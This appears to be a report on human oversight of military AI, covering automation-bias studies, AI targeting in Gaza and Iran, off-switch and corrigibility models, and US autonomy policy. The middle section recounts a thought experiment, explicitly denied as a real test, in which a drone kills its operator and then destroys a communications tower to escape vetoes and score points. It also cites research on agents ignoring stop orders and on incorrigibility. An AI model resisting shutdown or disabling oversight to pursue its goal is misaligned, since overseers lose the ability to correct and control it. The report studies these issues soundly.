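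Holding the right company liable is harder. Nvidia told Kramer that the Jetson Orin is a consumer-grade product for students, developers and startups, that it does not sell the module in Russia, and that resellers make it widely available. Someone else trained the computer to look for propane tanks. Whoever did so is probably in Russia, outside the jurisdiction of foreign courts, and may be a handful of freelancers like the ones Anthropic found. A liability rule would be easier to enforce against an established arms company that sells to several governments and has a reputation to protect. That could still be worthwhile, since such companies will probably build most of these weapons if armies start buying them in large numbers.

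## How well people approve or stop a machine's choices

A live link to a weapon helps only if the person using it stops the attacks that should not happen and lets the others proceed. In 2003, Patriot crews could abort their interceptors in flight but still shot down two friendly jets. Researchers have since tested cadets, sonar operators and thousands of members of the public on similar decisions, and reports from Gaza and Iran give some idea of how approval works in war.

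### Trusting too much, trusting too little and not watching

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes two forms of automation bias, or trusting a machine's output too readily. An officer may approve a strike because the software wrongly labels a bus as a missile launcher, or may overlook a real launcher because the software raised no alarm. People can also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice because it comes from a machine, which psychologists call algorithm aversion.

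Hawley saw Patriot crews lose vigilance on long, quiet watches, which is a separate problem. Experiments support Hawley's point that people check a reliable machine less. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Halving a system's error rate may therefore also make its supervisor less likely to catch the remaining errors.

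### A robot that answered at random

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked people to imagine that they were operating an armed drone. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight grey pictures of places for 0.65 seconds each, with a symbol marking each place as enemy or civilian. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. After hearing a robot's opinion, they could change their answer, and then they decided whether to fire a missile. They saw a reminder that mistakes could kill children, and the robot told them that it might be wrong, but they did not know that its answers were random.

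| | In the laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| First answers that were right | 72% | 65% |
| Answers changed when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Final answers that were right when the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |

When the robot disagreed with them, the online participants did worse than chance. The robot's appearance hardly mattered. Participants changed 65 per cent of their answers when the machine showed its verdict only in a text box, much as a military display might, and 68 per cent when it was a talking, animated humanoid.

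Much of this apparent gullibility was reasonable. Participants were on average only about 55 per cent confident in their first answers, and nobody told them afterwards who had been right. Few people would notice that the robot was answering at random from how often they disagreed with it. Someone who is right 72 per cent of the time would disagree with a robot that is right 90 per cent of the time in about four rounds out of twelve, and with a random one in about six of the twelve.

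Participants also changed their answers less often when their first answer was right or when it was "civilian", so their own judgement still had some influence. Holbrook and colleagues say that the task does not model real military targeting. It does show how easily people give up a judgement they are unsure of, even when the adviser has not been shown to be reliable.

### Nine thousand civilians and 236 cadets

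Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, used a task closer to air defence. They showed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, pictures of partly hidden aircraft and gave them 10 or 7 seconds to decide whether each aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. An adviser, described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, then gave an answer that was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their own answer.

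Participants in Horowitz and Kahn's study switched their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. Those with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched after about 20 per cent of the AI's recommendations, those with a little more after 25 per cent, and those with the most after 16 per cent. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that novices distrust AI, that people who know a little trust it too much, and that people trust it more sensibly as they learn more. But these figures also count people who switched from a wrong answer to a right one, so the fall to 16 per cent could reflect either good judgement or stubbornness.

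The participants were also bad at the task, averaging 2.65 correct answers out of 5 in practice rounds with no time limit, hardly better than guessing. People who cannot tell the aircraft apart have good reason to take advice. Such a sample can't show what happens when a skilled operator disagrees with a machine, or how fear, rank or a superior who wants more targets quickly would affect the decision. Some of these differences would probably make soldiers do better than civilians and others worse, so civilian results aren't necessarily a worst case.

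Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier experiment who were of similar age and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to identify the aircraft, cadets switched to the wrong answer about 8 per cent of the time when the AI's advice was wrong, and civilians about 18 per cent, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and background in AI. (The headline figures, 3.9 and 9.0 per cent, seem to be shares of all rounds with AI advice, right or wrong.) Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested, but this information had almost no effect on the civilians.

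This is encouraging, because the cadets had real time limits and a military education. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove training made the difference. West Point selects its students, and the civilians took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The cadets were also answering a survey for a little course credit, with nobody's life at stake.

Another of the study's findings is less convincing. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would make stubbornness a far bigger problem than gullibility. But the calculation for cadets covers 516 trials, and that is almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which a cadet received any AI advice:

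236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44 per cent ≈ 519

The 45 per cent therefore seems to include rounds in which a cadet had already given the right answer and the AI gave the same one. Those cadets had no different answer to switch to, so they did not reject the AI's advice.

### Trained operators after a night without sleep

Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, had 36 active-duty American professional sonar operators search images of the seabed for threats in four sessions, while staying awake for about 24 hours. In three of the sessions, software circled possible targets, with error rates like those of systems in use. The operators accepted 21 to 27 per cent of the false circles and rejected 17 to 22 per cent of the correct ones.

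These operators were clearly not approving everything, but when rested they found about 79 per cent of the main targets both with and without the software. Lack of sleep didn't lower that rate, perhaps because they had practised by then. But it made them worse at knowing when they were wrong, and by the last session they were more confident about their false alarms. Each set of images contained ten targets, so the experiment didn't reproduce a watch where nothing happens for weeks.

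Whether such a supervisor is worth having depends on what the system is for. Suppose that 950 of a weapon's 1,000 recommendations are right, and that its supervisor accepts 24 per cent of the wrong ones and rejects 20 per cent of the right ones. The supervisor then stops 38 of the 50 mistakes but also blocks 190 correct attacks, or five for every mistake stopped. That trade-off would be good for air strikes in a city, where most missed targets can be attacked later, but terrible for a gun defending a ship, because it would leave 190 incoming missiles unengaged.

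Cadets can also change their minds about what is right on an adviser's recommendation. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 American cadets work for three months in a simulated command post with either a robot or a human adviser. The cadets then chose, on a five-step scale, how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice in an imaginary war. When the adviser recommended the fewest deaths overall, which meant sacrificing the civilians, 30 of the 62 changed their answers. The adviser then recommended the opposite, and 28 of those 30 changed again.

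The robot persuaded 49 per cent of the cadets it advised, and the human adviser persuaded 48 per cent. Some of these cadets might have changed their minds on a second look even without advice, but the study had no unadvised group for comparison. Still, the result suggests that replacing the software with a staff officer would not by itself make a commander more independent.

### One person, many machines

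Armies hope to have one operator supervise many vehicles, which leaves less time for each. Suppose that every drone in a group needs a decision every five minutes, and that each decision takes 30 seconds. One person could in theory supervise ten drones, but only without breaks and if no two requests overlapped. If four requests arrive together, the fourth waits 90 seconds. If the fourth drone is a minute from its target when it sends the request, it will have either attacked without an answer or missed its chance before the operator gets to it.

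In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, Cummings and Guerlain (2007) measured a limit on how many missiles an operator can supervise. They had 42 U.S. Navy personnel redirect simulated missiles in flight to new targets. The operators performed significantly worse and understood the situation less well with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12. This limit would differ for other tasks, and better software might raise it, but only by leaving the operator fewer decisions.

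Newer software can produce solutions far faster than a supervisor can review them. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* describes an experiment in which two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. A person who spent 20 seconds on each solution would need more than 33 hours to read one program's output. Commanders can instead look at the best few solutions for each problem, but the software then selects those few.

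At a congressional hearing in September 2026, the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn doubted that someone supervising several AI systems could spot a bad recommendation in time. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," Mysyshyn said (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

### Lavender and the 20-second approval

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 published an investigation of Lavender, software that rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to an armed group. Its sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. One described spending about 20 seconds on each target and approving dozens a day. According to the officers, the main check was whether the target was a man, although the army knew that the software was wrong in about one case in ten. If this is right, an officer who approved 50 names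 a day would have approved about five wrong ones, or fewer if the check had removed any women.

The army denied using an AI system to identify terrorists. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence, and said that analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting in The Washington Post, also think the account of officers approving targets within seconds was probably wrong. In their view, the army's use of Lavender reflected how much uncertainty its commanders were willing to accept. Logs of the approvals would show how long officers took, but the army has not released them.

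If commanders decided to accept a known share of errors, automation bias is the wrong explanation for the officers' approvals. An officer who trusts a machine because of an order is following that order, and would approve many of the same names whether each review took 20 seconds or ten minutes. Kahn and colleagues make this point about military procedures in general. Training individual officers to be more sceptical would then achieve little unless the order also changed.

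If people did decide on Lavender's targets in 20 seconds, the army chose to give them so little time. The Patriot crew that destroyed the Tornado had a minute because they believed that a missile was coming at them. +972 reported that the army often bombed Lavender's targets at home, usually at night. Some of these chances to strike were probably short, since a target may leave home, but the army can check whether a man belongs to an armed group days before anyone knows where he will sleep.

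### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a United Nations mission counted 157 deaths and saw grounds to believe that the American strike was a war crime. At least 123 of the dead were children.

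The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so its findings are known only through officials who spoke to Bloomberg. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises their account, which lists flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI as contributing causes. The headline names only AI, though it is one of the four causes. *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (PressTV, 2026), from Iranian state television, adds that American officials knew within hours that their own forces were responsible. *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* (The Jerusalem Post) relays a CNN report that the Pentagon then put off reviewing the intelligence.

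The AI in question is the Maven Smart System, which combines images and other data to help staff find and rank targets. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school's site. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that AI had helped with the targeting. He said he believed a person had made the final decision, though this was not a finding of the inquiry.

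Nothing published suggests that the missiles selected the school in Minab autonomously, although some early commentary treated the strike as a warning about autonomous weapons. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reported a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. It is still unclear how the site got on to the target list and why nobody removed it.

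Several explanations fit what officials have said. Maven may have picked out the site from old images, and a hurried officer may have accepted it, which would be automation bias. Analysts may have listed the site long before, and Maven only passed on their mistake. Or the officer may have had doubts but no staff to look into them. In each case, a person could have approved the strike in good faith based on the same outdated images the software used. More time to study those images would not have helped, but recent ones might have saved the school.

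The planners probably had time to get one, because the United States and Israel chose when to start the war and a school is a fixed site. The difficulty was more likely the number of targets. Kahn and colleagues write that systems like Maven helped American forces attack thousands of targets in Iran in a short period and bring information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days.

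### The case for human judgement

Some experiments support the view that people add little to an automated system's decisions. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, people used an automated system to help them decide whether two pictures showed the same face. The system helped them most when they had the least time, but even with its help they did worse than the system did alone.

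The Air Force found a similar result for planning. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that people took about 19 minutes to produce battle plans and 48 per cent of their plans were workable, while the best software took less than a minute and 97 per cent of its plans were workable. The comparison somewhat favours the software because it uses the best of several programs. The scenario was also one that Air Force training does not usually cover, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026).

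All these tasks have a right answer defined in advance, but the best argument for human judgement is about situations for which nobody thought to define one. Paul Scharre, a former U.S. Army Ranger, describes such a situation in the book *Army of None* (2018). Scharre's sniper team was hiding on a mountain near the Afghan border with Pakistan when a girl of five or six walked a long loop around them with some goats. She was scouting for the Taliban, and fighters arrived soon afterwards. Scharre believes that the law of war would have allowed the team to shoot her because she was taking part in the fighting. Nobody on the team suggested it, but Scharre believes that a machine built to follow the law exactly might have shot her.

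A programmer who has read this story can forbid a machine to fire at children, but the next case will involve someone the programmer did not think of. The soldiers needed no such rule, because people can recognise a reason to hold fire that is missing from their instructions. People do not always act on such reasons, as the Russian pilots who hunt civilians show, but a machine that cannot recognise them can never act on them.

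In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in August 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, intercepted radio messages suggested that the enemy was closing in. Snipers reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, and two Rangers were wounded. Several reports had agreed and all were wrong, as with the Patriot batteries near Karbala.

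Ramos thinks software that compared the reports and pointed out contradictions might have helped that day, but still wants a person to make such decisions. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse them. On a city street, a child crouching by the road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and soldiers have to infer which from everything around the child.

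This is a strong argument for keeping soldiers in charge of close combat, but a weaker one for having a person approve a machine's strikes. Scharre's team could watch the girl, they had time to think, and no machine had labelled her a target. An officer who approves strikes from a list has the same capacity for mercy but may have none of these advantages, and so may see much less that would prompt it.

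### What helps

Training probably helps, since the West Point cadets resisted wrong advice better than civilians did. But a little training may be worse than none. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people with a modest background in AI were the most likely to follow its advice, so a short course that makes officers feel familiar with a system could lead them to trust it too much. The experiment compared different people, though, and no one has shown that a person's reliance on AI follows the same pattern as they learn more about it.

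Kahn and colleagues report that the most effective designs make people check the machine's answer independently, but that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. A label such as "command post, 94 per cent" gives an officer nothing to check. The date of the satellite image would be more useful, because an officer who sees that the image is years old can ask for a newer one.

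The face-matching experiment offers some support for an enforced delay, since people relied on the system most when they had the least time. It did not find that they accepted more of the system's errors, but the system made few. In Holbrook and colleagues' study, however, participants could look at the final picture for as long as they liked, and most still deferred to the robot, because the picture held no further evidence. A delay is most useful if the officer can use it to gather more evidence, for example by sending a drone to look.

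Giving each person fewer decisions would leave time for that. It would also make it practical to slip known mistakes into the list, much as airports test baggage screeners with images of fake weapons. Officers would learn how often they miss errors, which participants in Holbrook and colleagues' study were never told, and they would have a reason to keep looking for them.

Kahn and colleagues report that the U.S. Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to do with 20 people what had taken a targeting cell of more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The usual objection to having a second analyst find a recent picture of every building on an army's list is that armies don't have enough people, but a small part of the staff saved by the software could do this work.

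## When the goal conflicts with an order to stop: a thought experiment and a model

In 1960, two decades before warships carried the Phalanx, Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, published *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. The paper warns that people may start a machine and then be unable to interfere, because its action is "so fast and irrevocable" that they lack the information to step in before it is over. Wiener therefore argued that they should be quite sure the purpose they put into the machine is the one they really want, "and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

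Wiener thought that lack of information could be as disabling as lack of time. He compared it to ataxia, a disorder in which a patient's muscles work but send back no signals about where the limbs are, so the patient cannot stand. Similarly, someone with a working off switch may not know when to use it until it is too late. The Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado could have aborted the engagement but had no information that would have made them do so.

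Wiener's worry about purpose came from computers that played games. Computers that learned to play checkers could already beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of practice, and he expected armies to use learning machines to decide when to push the button in a nuclear war. Nobody could train such a machine on real nuclear wars, so it would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win "on points" and sacrifice the country's survival.

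Arthur Samuel, who had written a checkers program of this kind at IBM, disagreed in Science that September. A machine "is not a genie", he wrote, and any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified (reprinted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). Samuel was right that the goal comes from the programmer, but this hardly addresses Wiener's fear that programmers would specify the wrong goal and find out too late.

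### The drone that attacked its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the U.S. Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a London conference a story that could have come from Wiener's article. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator* quotes the account later published by the conference's host, the Royal Aeronautical Society. In a simulation, Hamilton said, a drone had to find and destroy anti-aircraft missile sites and earned points for each one it destroyed, but a human operator gave the final yes or no. Sometimes the operator said no, so the drone killed the operator, "because that person was keeping it from accomplishing its objective". The trainers then deducted points for killing the operator, and the drone instead destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

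No such simulation took place. After the story spread, Hamilton told the Society that he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. PolitiFact dates the Society's correction to 2 June. An Air Force spokesperson issued a denial the same day, according to Navy Times' *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023). The War Zone questioned whether headquarters would know about an obscure test at one base. That doubt would be fair if the denial stood alone, but Hamilton also said "we've never run that experiment". The story is therefore not evidence of how any real drone behaves.

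Hamilton still considered the outcome plausible, and simple arithmetic partly supports him. Suppose there are ten sites worth 10 points each, and the operator refuses permission for two. A drone that obeys scores 80, and one that prevents the refusals scores 100. With a 50-point penalty for killing the operator, a drone that does so scores only 50, but one that destroys the tower still scores 100. The trainers could penalise that too, and then the next workaround, but any method they had not penalised would still gain the drone 20 points over obeying.

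The drone in the story also had a badly designed veto. The War Zone asked how a drone that needed a person's approval to strike could have attacked that person without it. Presumably the drone could fire unless it was told not to, so destroying the tower ensured that no veto could reach it. If the weapon had needed a coded approval before release, a drone that destroyed the tower would have scored nothing from then on. This lock removes the incentive to attack the link, but the drone would still have an incentive to get approval by sending the operator a misleading picture.

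### The off-switch game

For Hamilton's imaginary drone, a refusal is only an obstacle. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, described a machine for which a refusal is useful information. Their model has one human and one robot, and the robot is considering an action without knowing how much it is worth to the human. Call that worth U, which is negative if the action does harm. The robot has three options:

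- It can act at once, bypassing the human. The result is worth U.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The human then either allows it, for a result worth U, or switches the robot off, for 0.

The robot's payoff is the same as the human's. If the human allows the action only when U is positive, waiting keeps the good outcomes and replaces the bad ones with zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting is then never worse than the other two options, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks that U could be either positive or negative. The advantage over the next best option is

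gain from waiting = the smaller of (chance of benefit × average benefit) and (chance of harm × average harm)

The result holds only if the human's refusal is related to the action's worth. If lightning switched the robot off at random, the interruption would give it no information, and waiting would never beat choosing the better of acting and shutting down. The robot must also be uncertain of U, because a robot that is certain has nothing to learn from the human and will wait only if the human never makes a mistake. Hamilton's drone was certain, because its designers had fixed the number of points for destroying a site, and no veto could change it.

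Human error weakens the case for waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger a big red off switch. They model an imperfect human as someone who allows the action with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−U/β</sup>). When β is close to zero, the human is nearly always right, and as β grows, the decision approaches a coin toss. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, worked out exactly where waiting stops being worthwhile for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. It should wait as long as

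|μ| ≤ σ² ÷ 2β

A robot that is twice as unsure should therefore keep asking about actions that look up to four times as good. But designers cannot simply make the robot as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more doubt than the evidence justifies defers more but is less useful, and that the loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

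All this depends on assumptions, few of which hold for a weapon: the robot has the same payoff as the human, the human knows what the action is worth, the robot loses nothing by asking and always gets an answer, and a single robot plays the game once.

### What a late or wrong answer costs

An example invented for this report shows what happens when answers can be late or wrong. A drone has found what its software classifies as a missile launcher. There is a 0.8 probability that the target is a launcher, in which case destroying it would be worth +10, and a 0.2 probability that it is a civilian lorry, in which case destroying it would be worth −30.

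acting alone = 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2

asking a perfect judge = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

The gain of 6 is exactly the expected harm to the lorry, which the judge prevents.

Now suppose the answer arrives in time with probability q, and the drone aborts if it receives no answer. Asking is then worth 8q, which is more than acting alone is worth when q is above 0.25. If the link works nine times in ten, asking is worth 7.2. Under heavy jamming, when only one answer in ten arrives in time, asking is worth 0.8, and a machine that only maximised its score would attack without asking.

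If the judge also wrongly approves a share e of the bad cases, asking is worth

q × (8 − 6e)

If the judge approves half the attacks on lorries, the value of asking falls to 5q, so asking is better than acting alone only if the answer arrives in time more than 40 per cent of the time. If the judge approves everything, the value is 2q, which is never better than acting alone. Real supervisors also reject good targets. With the error rates of the sonar operators whom Smith and colleagues tested, asking is also worth about 5q, so supervisors with those error rates would still be worth asking on most links.

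The drone could instead proceed when it hears nothing. With a perfect judge, asking is then worth

8q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 6q

This is better than acting alone for any q above zero, since the worst that can happen is what the drone would have done anyway. It also beats aborting on silence, by 2(1 − q). But that ranking depends on the harm being −30. At −50, acting alone is worth −2, and a drone that cannot ask should do nothing. If answers arrive in time half the time and the judge is perfect, the results are:

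| | Value if the harm is −30 | Value if the harm is −50 | Chance of destroying a lorry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting alone | 2 | −2 | 20% |
| Asking, and aborting on silence | 4 | 4 | 0% |
| Asking, and proceeding on silence | 5 | 3 | 10% |

The better default changes at a harm of −40, where acting alone is worth zero. Whether a jammed drone should attack therefore depends on whether its programmers set the harm to the people in the lorry at −39 or −41, and nobody can justify a number that precisely. It depends just as much on the classifier. With the harm at −30, the drone should proceed on silence only if the probability of a launcher is above 0.75, so software that reports 0.8 when the true probability is 0.74 would lead to the wrong default.

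The formula also treats silence as unrelated to what the target is. In Ukraine, Russian units put jammers around valuable equipment, so a lost link might be evidence that the object is a real launcher. That would favour proceeding, at least until the enemy noticed and started jamming civilian traffic too. The drone still could not tell from the silence whether a family was standing next to the launcher.

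### Where the other assumptions fail

The assumption that the machine and the human share a payoff is the most important one, and programmers can break it by accident. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) constructs cases in which errors in the programmed reward remove the machine's incentive to follow a shutdown command. Carey prefers systems that shut down under weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified module works correctly. A lock that releases a weapon only on a coded yes could be such a module. It would still work if the drone's estimate of U were completely wrong, as long as the drone could not bypass it.

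In war, asking a human takes time and can give away a position. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, found that small changes in the penalty for asking, the human's rationality or the number of rounds can each produce a machine that does not defer. Human attention is also limited, and *The Oversight Game* (2025) models when a machine should call on it.

The human and the machine may also know different things. A drone's camera may show what kind of vehicle is below, while only headquarters knows that a ceasefire has begun. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) proved that in such cases even a machine that shares a perfectly rational human's aims can sometimes do better by not asking. In the paper's example, an AI helps someone delete files. The user knows whether the computer runs the old or the new operating system,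 and the AI knows which of the two its code will work on, but neither can tell the other. Running new code on an old computer crashes it and loses the pair 5 points, whereas running old code on a new computer loses only 1. The pair can average at most 1 point if the AI always waits for permission, but they average 1.75 if it runs old code at once and asks only about new code.

The difficulty disappears if one side can tell the other everything it knows, because the other can then decide safely. But Garber and colleagues found cases in which adding a limited communication channel made the machine defer less. An underwater vehicle that can send its operator only a few words by sound has such a channel.

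Some researchers conclude that a good robot should sometimes disobey. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) proves that the best possible robot follows every order only if the human is rational, because blind obedience also carries out the human's mistakes. Disobedience is less attractive in a weapon, since the robot's own estimate of what people want may be wrong. An army could let a machine refuse an order to fire but never an order to stop. Even that would be dangerous for a gun defending a ship, where refusing to fire could kill the crew.

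Waiting for human approval is harder when a rival system might act first. Agrawal and colleagues imagine two countries whose AI systems defend them against cyber attacks. Each system would wait for approval if it were alone. If both wait, each country gets 6 points, and if both act, each gets 3. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. A system should therefore wait if its rival is expected to wait, but act if the estimated chance of the rival acting is above two in three. The payoffs are invented, but two fleets with automatic weapons could face the same problem in a crisis, and neither could solve it by improving only its own off switch.

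The game also reduces stopping to one person and one switch. Perez (2026) argues in *The Law of Stop*, a study of AI governance, that stopping is an institutional practice that requires rules about who may stop a system and on what evidence. Stopping can fail even in the simplest case. In February 2026 a man became trapped at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. He died ten days later. The button worked and nobody needed permission to press it, but q, in the terms of the drone example, was close to zero.

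Nor do recent AI agents always respect an order to stop, as Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) found in *ShutdownMod*.

### Harms that the law does not trade

The worked example puts the value of the launcher and the harm to the people in the lorry on one scale, so a large enough benefit can outweigh any harm. If the launcher were worth 100 instead of 10, acting alone would be worth 74 and asking a perfect judge would be worth 80q. With abort as the default, the drone should ask only if q, the chance of an answer arriving in time, exceeded 92.5 per cent. The case for waiting for a person therefore weakens as the target becomes more valuable.

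International humanitarian law works differently. Under the rule of distinction, nobody may direct an attack at civilians, however much it would help to win the war. The rule of proportionality does involve weighing, since it forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. But it applies to each attack separately, so a commander cannot use nine lawful strikes to justify excessive civilian harm in a tenth. It also doesn't specify how many civilian deaths would be acceptable for destroying a launcher.

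Destroying the lorry by mistake would not necessarily be a crime, but the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. If an operator could have looked at the picture in time, a drone that attacked at 80 per cent confidence without asking might well put its commander in breach of that duty, even though the attack's expected score was positive.

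There is also a moral objection. Schwarz, in *Silicon Valley Goes to War*, takes up Wiener's warning and adds one from the philosopher Günther Anders, who feared that computers would force people to treat the destruction of human life as a matter of profit and loss. The calculation can include only what someone has turned into a number. One could reply that commanders already make such trade-offs. Writing the numbers down also lets others criticise them, but the programmer has to choose them before anyone knows who is in the lorry.

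Designers can instead rank some goals strictly above others. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) does this for accepting correction. It gives the AI several separate goals in a fixed order, so that no amount of success at its task can make up for disabling the off switch. A weapon's designers could likewise rank protecting civilians above destroying launchers. But taken literally, a rule against any risk to civilians would forbid almost every attack, because no classifier is ever certain. Somebody still has to decide how much certainty to require, and the law specifies no percentage. If a commander sets the minimum at 95 per cent, the drone in the example may not attack on its own at 80 per cent, however valuable the launcher is.

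## The United States directive on autonomy in weapons

Under Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023, senior U.S. military officials must decide beforehand how often a weapon's software may be wrong when it recognises targets itself. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the rewritten directive, sets no maximum error rate. It requires officials to reduce the risk of attacking the wrong thing to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and states that this does not mean minimising risk "by never engaging targets".

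The directive does not apply to cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles, mines, or munitions that an operator steers by hand, for example through a wire. Fibre-optic drones like those used in Ukraine would probably fall outside it, which makes sense because the pilot can call off the attack until impact. The exclusion of mines is harder to defend, because a new mine like CAPTOR, which attacked submarines without anyone's approval, would need no review under this policy.

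### Judgement without a person in the loop

The directive's central requirement is that weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Neither version defines "appropriate", and even officers have misread the phrase. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, a division chief in the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said that policy required a human "within the decision cycle" to authorise an engagement. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* says he was wrong, and Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, lists the supposed human-in-the-loop rule among the myths about American policy.

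The directive's text supports the view that a person need not authorise every shot. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once switched on, attacks "without further intervention by an operator", and then sets out how officials may approve such a weapon. That procedure would be pointless if the directive required a person to authorise each shot.

The drafters could do this because commanders can also exercise judgement in advance, by choosing the weapon, its targets, the area and the duration. The directive's provisions for live intervention are more modest. Operators must get feedback on the system's status and have clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. Under the 2023 version, controls should also make clear which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform itself. Such controls might have helped the officer near Karbala in 2003 who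 ordered Patriot launchers to ready status, apparently without realising that the battery would then fire by itself.

American officials have defended the vagueness of "appropriate". Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* cites a 2016 statement to the United Nations in which they argued that the right level of judgement depends on where and how a weapon operates. This is reasonable, since a rule strict enough for a drone over a city would prevent a ship from defending itself with its automatic gun. But because "appropriate" can fit any weapon, it gives officials little basis for rejecting one, so the directive's more specific duties matter more.

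### Finish in time and in the area, or stop

The most useful of these duties requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a period and area consistent with the intentions of its commander and operator. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing.

The directive allows a weapon that has lost contact with its operator to continue only within the limits set for it. Suppose a commander gives a drone 40 minutes to find and attack a radar inside a square 10 km on each side, and jamming cuts the link after 15 minutes. The drone may keep searching for the remaining 25 minutes because it is still doing what the commander intended. If it hasn't found the radar by then, it has to stop, because it needs an operator's permission to continue and can't receive it while the link is down.

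The 2012 version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, had a time limit but no limit on area. Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted it, compares the two versions in detail in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) and concludes that the department can no longer field autonomous weapons that are "unbounded in time and geography". That is true, but the directive sets no maximum for either time or area, so a commander might intend a drone to search a whole province for a week. It also does not specify what a drone with a live warhead should do after it ends an engagement, whereas the 1907 rules required drifting mines to become harmless within an hour.

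Scharre also points out that the wording was softened elsewhere in the same passage. In 2012 testing and training had to "ensure" that weapons met these standards, but since 2023 they only have to "provide sufficient confidence". The newer wording is more realistic, because no test can guarantee how software will behave in battle, but it also leaves officials to decide how much confidence is sufficient.

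### The missing sentence on lost communications

Semi-autonomous weapons engage only targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected. The 2012 version required engineers to design those mounted on uncrewed vehicles so that, if communications failed or became poor, they would not select and attack anything that an authorised person had not already selected. For example, a drone that had locked on to a truck could finish its attack after jamming but could not search for another truck.

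The 2023 version dropped this rule. It mentions communications problems and jamming only as possible causes in its definition of "failure". The locked-on drone may still finish its attack, because the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes terminal guidance to a target an operator has selected.

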